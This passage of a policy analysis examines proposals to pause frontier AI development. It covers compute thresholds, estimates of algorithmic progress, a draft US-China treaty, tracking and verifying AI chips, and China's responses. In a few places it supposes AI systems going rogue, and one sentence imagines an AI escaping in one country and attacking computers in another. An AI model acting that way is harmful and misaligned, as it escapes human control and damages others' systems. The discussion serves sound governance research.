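- A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it says little about whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can also prepare for it in advance.
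- Progress in preparedness, such as better alignment methods or defenses against misuse, measures the danger more accurately. But experts disagree about how much progress would be enough.
- A period without AI incidents is easy to check. However, it is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the signatories couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

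This plan answers part of Barnett's objection, since the agreement would eventually lapse even if nobody had decided how to end it. But the overhang could be very large by then. On a fixed budget, five years of cheaper chips would allow runs 3.7 times the size of the limit. If the available computing power kept tripling each year, runs could be 243 times the limit. That is probably much too high, because developers would have to keep investing fully for five years in chips they couldn't combine into larger runs. Even so, a disagreement among the signatories could cause the sudden release that a gradual exit is meant to prevent. A safer default would be for the limit to rise slowly on a fixed schedule if the talks failed.

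Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke's example is a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so the signatories would be free to resume larger runs by the time the outsider was ready. This protects them from being overtaken, but a country that withdrew could also start using its own overhang after four months. The other signatories would have those four months to persuade it to stay or prepare to follow.

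## Limiting only the largest training runs

A limit on training compute can become ineffective long before anyone lifts it, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of this reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A pause on only the largest training runs could hold for several years at the slowest estimated rate, but might last little more than a year at the fastest.

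### What a compute threshold covers

A frontier-only pause appeals to many advocates because it restricts little. People could keep using existing models, and universities and start-ups could keep training small ones. Only the few companies that can afford the largest runs would have to stop them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 23 days at the speed assumed earlier for gpt-oss-120B.

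*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that need oversight. More compute usually produces a more capable model. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. Testing a model's capabilities is a better guide to its dangers, but it can't be done until the model exists.

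For a language model that uses all its weights on every token, training compute is roughly:

6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An inspector can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

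The rule also has to define which computing counts toward the limit. After pretraining, developers refine the model with further training. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, yet refinements made after pretraining could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They recommended counting only pretraining, partly because developers repeat the later stages often. The AI Act suggests counting both. A ban would need the broader rule, because companies now put much more compute into the later stages than before and could otherwise keep improving a model whose pretraining stayed under the limit.

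The AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used thresholds to trigger duties such as reporting and testing. The researcher Sara Hooker considers even these uses unwise and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold should only be a first filter, with closer tests used to determine what a developer must do. That defense doesn't extend to a ban, because an outdated ban lets developers legally train the models it was meant to prevent, whereas an outdated reporting threshold means a regulator misses some notifications.

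### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous model would take *C* FLOP to train with today's methods, and the law forbids runs above *T*. If methods become *r* times as efficient each year, the same model needs only *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The threshold stops working when this equals *T*, which happens after:

*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*r*)

The table gives the result in years.

| Compute for a dangerous model today, relative to the limit | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 60 |
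|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Making the limit ten times stricter adds 2.1 years if *r* is 3, but only about seven months if *r* is 60. If the pause also halved the speed of research, every figure in the table would double.

Nobody knows *C*, since nobody has built the model in question. A government's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would shift the date by a year if *r* is 10.

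Developers would need some of this time even without a pause. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Suppose the limit equals today's largest run and a dangerous model needs 100 times as much effective compute. Without a pause, effective compute would grow by a factor of 5*r* each year. With *r* at 3, developers would reach the dangerous level in 1.7 years instead of 4.2, so the pause would delay them by two and a half years. The delay would be ten months with *r* at 10 and about four months with *r* at 60.

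Today's leaders would probably still be the first to build a dangerous model under the limit, because they would keep their researchers and most of the chips they use for experiments. Followers could match the size of the leaders' runs, but they would also need equally good methods. A developer whose methods were a year behind would need *r* times as much compute, so it would reach the dangerous level a year later. A worldwide frontier-only pause is therefore less likely than a unilateral one to put careless developers in front. Its weakness is that every developer can legally approach the dangerous level.

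Developers could also make a threshold less effective by spreading training over many small sites or by using more inference, which no existing threshold regime covers, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

### Why estimates of progress differ

The best-known estimate is 3-fold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It is based on a statistical model fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, not the later stages that produced reasoning models. With updated data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

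*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the capability index described earlier and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. The result depends heavily on how much capability a given increase in compute adds, which the analysts had to infer from a few families of models. When they looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, the typical figure was 10-fold, but individual comparisons ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

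The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft agreement for a worldwide halt. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher took several score levels on the Intelligence Index, listed the models that reached each level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 a year at one level and 30,000 at another. The median was 16. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

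A commenter objected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had made the starting points too high, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold again for the median. Scher also checked the result against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year. Scher forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

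At the other extreme, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they did not test synthetic data, later stages of training or the leading companies' private methods.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of the earlier estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It attributes much of the uncertainty to missing data, since companies rarely publish their training compute. Some of the statistical models also rely on the false assumption that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Tuning to benchmarks can make newer AI models look more efficient than they are.

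| Estimate | What it measures | *r* | Years until a 100-fold gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs with public methods and data | 1.57 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute needed for a given capability score | 6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10 | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | Matching existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.7 |
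| Scher, weighted average | Matching existing models, 2023–2025 | 60 | 1.1 |

Some commonly quoted figures don't belong in the formula because they measure the cost of running models, while a training threshold depends on the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better methods accounting for about a factor of 3.

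Scher distinguishes catching up with an existing model from advancing the frontier. Catching up can be faster, partly because developers can distill the existing model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If a frontier-only pause started in time, there would be no dangerous model to distill. Scher's figures are a better guide to how soon small developers could reproduce today's best models than to how soon they could surpass them. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 2 × 10²⁴ a year from now.

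The lower rates are therefore the better guide to when someone would first build a dangerous model under the limit. But if a developer that broke the limit, or a state not bound by it, built one with a larger run, others could learn from that model, and the higher rates would apply.

### Whether large-scale gains help small developers

Even the 3-fold estimate may be too high if training runs stop growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more compute they needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than 10-fold. Adding others from the published literature kept the total below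 100-fold.

Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. The team compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimated that the Transformer's advantage there was 352-fold. Correcting the balance between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. They estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

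So small developers gained much less from better methods than the headline figures suggest. For runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of better chips. But companies working just below a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP would have far larger runs than those for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain, so they would not be small in this sense.

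Under a cap, however, those companies would have to stop scaling up, so the methods they already used would bring no further savings and they would need new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate the effect of holding training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Methods would have taken about 13 months to double in efficiency, instead of about 7. That lowers *r* from 3.3 to 1.9, and a 100-fold gap would last seven years instead of four. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than people had assumed, and that governments would have less need to restrict research.

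The figures for 2023 call for caution because they extrapolate very far beyond the experiments, which went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for caution: researchers may have found methods that favor large runs because companies were building ever larger ones. Under a cap, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work best at the permitted size.

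Better training data could also keep improving efficiency under a cap. In Patel and Han's experiments, data improved efficiency 12-fold over six years, while model design improved it only 3.7-fold. They think careful data selection may matter most for small models, which have less capacity to spare for poor data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that, apart from the Transformer, changes to the core training method have probably improved efficiency less than 10-fold in total since 2018. It attributes much of the other progress to data, distillation and engineering for particular hardware. A cap would probably lower *r*, but nobody has measured by how much.

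### How much compute new methods need

A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett who took part in the 2023 debate.

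Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. Both companies had published unusually detailed accounts of their training. For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper and added up the operations used to train every model in it, including the models that served only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, in trillions of operations a second (TFLOP/s). These are some of the results:

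| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Chip speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the model within a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

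The two measures can differ widely. ZeRO needed a lot of hardware but almost no training, because it does the same mathematics more efficiently and a few training steps are enough to test it. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under different caps. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half. So would capping hardware at eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

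If the innovations had all been equally valuable, losing half of them would have halved the pace of research. With *r* at 3, a 100-fold gap would then last 8.4 years instead of 4.2. But Gundlach and colleagues found that a few innovations produced most of the gains. The Transformer, which produced the largest gain, used about a hundredth of the hardware that the eight-chip cap allows. Correcting the balance between model size and data took many large runs, so a strict cap would probably have delayed that discovery.

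The study probably underestimates how much compute researchers used. It counts only experiments reported in the papers and omits failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. It also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all innovations in the later stages of training. Some papers contained too little information for an estimate. Developers tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

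Researchers used as much compute as they did partly because they had it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, or let their chips run for longer. The original papers therefore don't show the minimum compute each discovery required.

Research is also using more compute. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, total FLOP grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Both grew faster than computing power per dollar, so researchers also spent more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that use substantial compute will need 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The growing need for compute fits better with Epoch AI's view that the companies with the most compute make many of the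 biggest advances.

### Lowering the limit or restricting research

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep the same margin of safety, officials would have to divide the threshold by *r* every year. If it started at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 H100s could complete the largest legal run in about 23 days. After three yearly cuts, 37 H100s could complete the largest legal run in that time if *r* is 3, and one could if *r* is 10.

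By then the pause would have lost its main advantages, because inspectors would have to watch small clusters instead of a few data centers, and the ban would affect universities and start-ups and cover more harmless models. Heim and Koessler note that better methods can also be a reason to raise a threshold, because they bring more and more developers with modest resources within its scope. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett expects compute-based limits to eventually become infeasible if methods keep improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

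Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. In the formula, a threshold lasts only a few months if training a dangerous model already takes no more than about three times the limit. If the gap is 100-fold, the threshold lasts longer, but it would last a decade only if *r* stayed below about 1.6.

The restrictions could target research that makes AI more capable in general and exempt narrower work. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett believes that few people can currently advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them for a secret program. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified laboratories. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less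 if AI systems learned to do the research themselves. Even the draft agreement for a worldwide halt, which proposes a ban on research, calls such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea", as Forethought notes.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, suggests that regulators could focus on efficiency research. In the paper's model, AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and its efficiency also improves fast enough. The second condition barely holds, since each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the acceleration would stop if that figure were 2 or lower. Reducing the return on research by about 6% would be enough to stop it, but the estimate is so uncertain that the necessary reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Regulators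 would also have to measure efficiency reliably, and Tadepalli finds that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Capping the compute used for research may be easier to enforce than banning ideas. Barnett's 2025 study describes two ways to do this. Governments could give each developer a compute budget, perhaps 10²¹ FLOP a month, and enforce it through cloud providers or counters built into chips. Or they could limit the hardware each developer owns, using a registry of chips and a way to verify their location.

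A cap of eight H100s for everyone would end most of the freedom that a frontier-only pause is supposed to preserve. A cap near Barnett's projections for 2028 would mainly affect large companies and let most university groups continue as before. A fixed limit on training runs becomes weaker over time, but a fixed cap on research would become stricter if the compute needed for new methods keeps rising. Governments could use both. Larsen and Dean similarly propose limiting the share of compute that companies devote to capabilities research. Large companies would still have an incentive to find ways to experiment with less compute, and a small group might still discover something like the Transformer.

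### Karnofsky on partial pauses

In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers whether an incomplete pause would be better than none. He writes that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop making general AI more capable, stop building the hardware most useful for large training runs, and stop research that could contribute significantly to either. Development would resume only in steps that people could show carried a negligible risk of catastrophe. This might take decades, with several pauses along the way. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

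But Karnofsky feared that campaigning for this would produce a partial pause instead. Like Belrose, he worried that researchers would move abroad and that less careful people would take over the work. Companies might also improve models in new ways that the ban didn't cover. He also thought that a dangerous model might require only a modest increase in scale over the models of the time, or better refinements to an existing one. In the formula's terms, *C*/*T* might already be close to 1, and a threshold set at the frontier would then provide almost no time.

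Even so, he judged that a frontier-only pause would probably be good if Congress, with broad public support, banned training runs larger than those used for the best existing models until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks. He would support this even if other countries had not joined, domestic enforcement was weak at first, and chips and methods kept improving. He thought the law would show the world how seriously the United States took the danger, which could lead to better enforcement and an international agreement.

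He judged that a similar pause imposed by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgment. Neither pause would limit algorithmic progress, so their thresholds would become ineffective at the same rate. The law is better only if governments use the time it gains to agree on stronger limits. With a 100-fold gap and *r* between 3 and 10, governments would have two to four years.

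## One compute limit for every country

Advocates of an international compute-based pause respond to the diffusion objection by proposing the same limit for followers as for leaders. If every country kept to the limit, nobody could use the pause to overtake, so a short lead would matter much less. The plan works only if inspectors can find and check the world's AI chips, and if the United States and China agree to let them. Inspectors could probably find the large data centers today, but they lack reliable tools for checking what the chips inside are doing. In 2026 neither government was willing to accept a limit.

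### The draft agreement, step by step

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty text with a commentary on each article. An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Both would have to approve every new decision. A technical body would organize inspections, and either country could veto its actions.

The rules depend on how much compute a training run uses:

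| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the second row, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, so a company couldn't use it to test new ones. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

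The rule on further training deals with models that have already spread. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the published weights, but the rule would stop companies from turning these models into much stronger ones.

The draft also covers any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to house all such clusters at sites it had declared to the technical body and provide a register of the chips. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already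 do.

The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming the chips use a fast, less precise number format. At the speed assumed earlier for gpt-oss-120B, 10²⁴ FLOP would take four years.

Because better methods would weaken any fixed limit, the draft also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It exempts narrow, application-specific AI. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

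If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, which seems to allow sabotage or military force. Countries that didn't join would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

Scher and colleagues admit that no government was ready for such an agreement when they wrote the draft. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as political support grows. Countries could also consolidate their chips in stages, starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100s, perhaps within ten days, and then sites of more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would be easier for inspectors to manage, but it would give countries more time to hide their smaller clusters.

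### A pause button and other designs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". One of its authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. Most of the paper's mechanisms come from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the paper relies more on hardware than that work did. For example, chips might stop after a set number of operations or need a license to keep running.

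| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Left open, with 10²⁵ FLOP as an example |
| Size of cluster that triggers controls | 16 H100s | Left open, with 10²⁰ operations a second as an example, or about 100,000 H100s |
| Main form of control | Inspectors at declared sites | Limits built into chips, a global chip registry, and quotas on production |
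| Response to better methods | Ban the research | Lower the limit |
| State of the proposal | Treaty text with illustrative numbers | Framework that still needs hardware research |

The two proposals differ most in how they deal with better methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the threshold when a new model matched the performance of older ones with less compute. This avoids policing research, but the panel could act only after someone had built such a model. If methods improved tenfold a year and the panel met every six months, the threshold would be about three times too high just before each meeting.

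Finke's five-year agreement would be easier to leave than the draft by Scher and colleagues. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause before the talks begin, while Scher and colleagues would build up mutual limits from small first steps. The approach of Scher and colleagues keeps the American lead while the two countries negotiate, but it also lets development continue.

### Why advocates want to control chips

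Only a handful of companies can make the chips that large training runs need. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Those plants need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print very fine circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Two or three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use.

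Inspectors at these few factories could record each AI chip as it left and track it to a declared data center. AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they come with much more fast memory. Since a chip is useful for only a few years, a country that lost its supply would gradually lose the ability to train large models.

China's own chip industry is the main exception. Its output is small, but foreign inspectors have no access to it. If China joined, its factories would be monitored like everyone else's, but if it stayed out, they would give it a supply of chips that other countries couldn't cut off.

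Another difficulty is that TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and would object to treating as a separate state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

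The draft also lets the council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement, but it would also reduce the overhang of unused chips when the limits were lifted.

### Finding the chips

How hard a cluster is to find depends on its size. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments with the training times at the speed assumed earlier.

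| Cluster size (H100s) | How hard it is to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 8 months | 63 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in about three weeks, but with today's methods the resulting model would be trained on only a fifth of the compute used for gpt-oss-120B. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take years on that cluster, and a cluster large enough to finish it within months would be much easier to find. The low limit therefore provides a safety margin, because inspectors can miss small violations without missing the dangerous ones.

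The margin shrinks as methods improve, so an agreement that doesn't limit research would soon depend on finding clusters that may be too small to detect.

Satellite images help with large sites but give only rough chip counts. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the data center in Inner Mongolia was almost four times their lowest. Observers can see that such a site exists, but they would need to go inside to know whether its owner had left 10,000 chips off the register.

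Some chips reached China despite American export rules. When China joined the agreement, it would have to declare these chips and reveal who had bought them and how. It might refuse unless the agreement included an amnesty.

Military and intelligence sites are even harder to monitor. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there. The automated equipment is the part of the system furthest from ready, so each side would be least confident about the sites it had most reason to suspect.

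States that refuse to join pose a different problem, because everyone would know about them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In the toy model from earlier, catching up takes four years if the country moves at half the leaders' old pace. An agreement between the two would therefore provide far more time than an American pause alone. The two could use that time to persuade or pressure the others, who would mostly depend on chips from countries inside the agreement.

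### Checking what the chips do

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what it claims to be, and they have to confirm that there is no large undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent sources of evidence:

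| Source of evidence | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep trustworthy records of what each chip ran | Basic versions are common, but inspectors can't rely on them yet |
| Taps on the network between chips | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs new equipment and analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs sensors and separate, trusted computers |
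| Whistleblower programs | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in what people say | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and projects | Already in use for other purposes |

The three sources that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Nobody knows how much assurance, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods could eventually be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers have solved several difficult problems and attackers have tested the solutions.

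Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop. New chips would then have to replace the old ones, although engineers might be able to retrofit existing chips in one to two years. In the meantime, their plan would rely on monitoring by people and cameras. The IAEA provides a good precedent, as it already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras.

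A complete shutdown would be easier to verify than a partial one, because an inspector can see whether a data center has power. It is much harder to tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model, since both involve the same kinds of arithmetic. The draft therefore requires a site to switch off its chips if inspectors can't confirm what the chips are doing. It also lets the technical body slow the connections between chips, so that they can still answer users' questions but can't easily work together on a large training run. With today's tools, countries would have to accept either some uncertainty or the loss of many useful AI services.

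Baker and colleagues consider operations that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. Their methods therefore suit a pause on the largest runs better than a limit this low. They also warn that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer. Inspectors might prove that every run stayed below the limit and still be wrong about what a model trained within it could do.

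### How China has responded

Beijing showed its attitude most clearly in its reaction to Amodei's September essay, which called for cooperation with China on pacing and for continued restrictions on chip sales to the country. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

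Chinese analysts questioned the companies' motives. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other companies (Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). The experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who opposed a moratorium, and thought that both groups wanted to contain China. *Global Times* is a state-run newspaper, so these comments are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese experts think in private.

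All of them were responding to a slowdown that came with export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would ask what cooperation could look like while Washington restricted China's access to chips. China could respond differently to an offer of equal limits.

Comments in December were more discouraging, because they rejected slowing down in general. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to determine the pace, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes the remarks as a direct response to the essays Amodei and Altman had published two days earlier.

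Gao would still accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are among the systems pause advocates fear most. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. If so, governments would have to impose restrictions before such a model existed, and a limit on training compute is one of the few ways to do that.

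The Chinese government also has its own worries about AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), President Xi Jinping said during a visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. But a government that fears for its stability might tighten control over what Chinese companies release at home and see no need to limit training.

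### The incident channel

In the one concrete step from the Washington summit in September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the title doesn't mean that the talks are limited to AI beyond human abilities.

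Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But by November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

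The hotline resembles the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with. It could help if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the second country might otherwise mistake the attack for an act of war. But it doesn't require either country to count its chips, admit inspectors or limit anything.

American leaders are also an obstacle. The day before Guo's remarks, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. So both governments currently treat a limit on AI development as a loss, and China would have little reason to negotiate seriously over an offer that Washington hadn't made.

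Baker and colleagues note that a crisis can change this quickly. The Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union toward arms control, and a near-disaster involving AI might have a similar effect. It would then be very important for inspection methods to be already tested and ready, because the opportunity might not last.

### Why a country that is behind might want a freeze

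A country that expects to lose a race has more to gain from stopping it than the leader does. Suppose each country values building superintelligence first, and safely, at 100 points. It values the rival doing so at 30 points, and a catastrophe at zero. If *p* is the chance of getting there first and *q* is the chance of catastrophe, racing is worth:

(1 − *q*) × (100*p* + 30(1 − *p*)) points

A country should accept a freeze only if it values the freeze more than that. The table gives this minimum for each country.

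| Chance that China is first | China, *q* = 10% | United States, *q* = 10% | China, *q* = 50% | United States, *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 77 | 22 | 43 |
| 35% | 49 | 68 | 27 | 38 |
| 50% | 59 | 59 | 33 | 33 |

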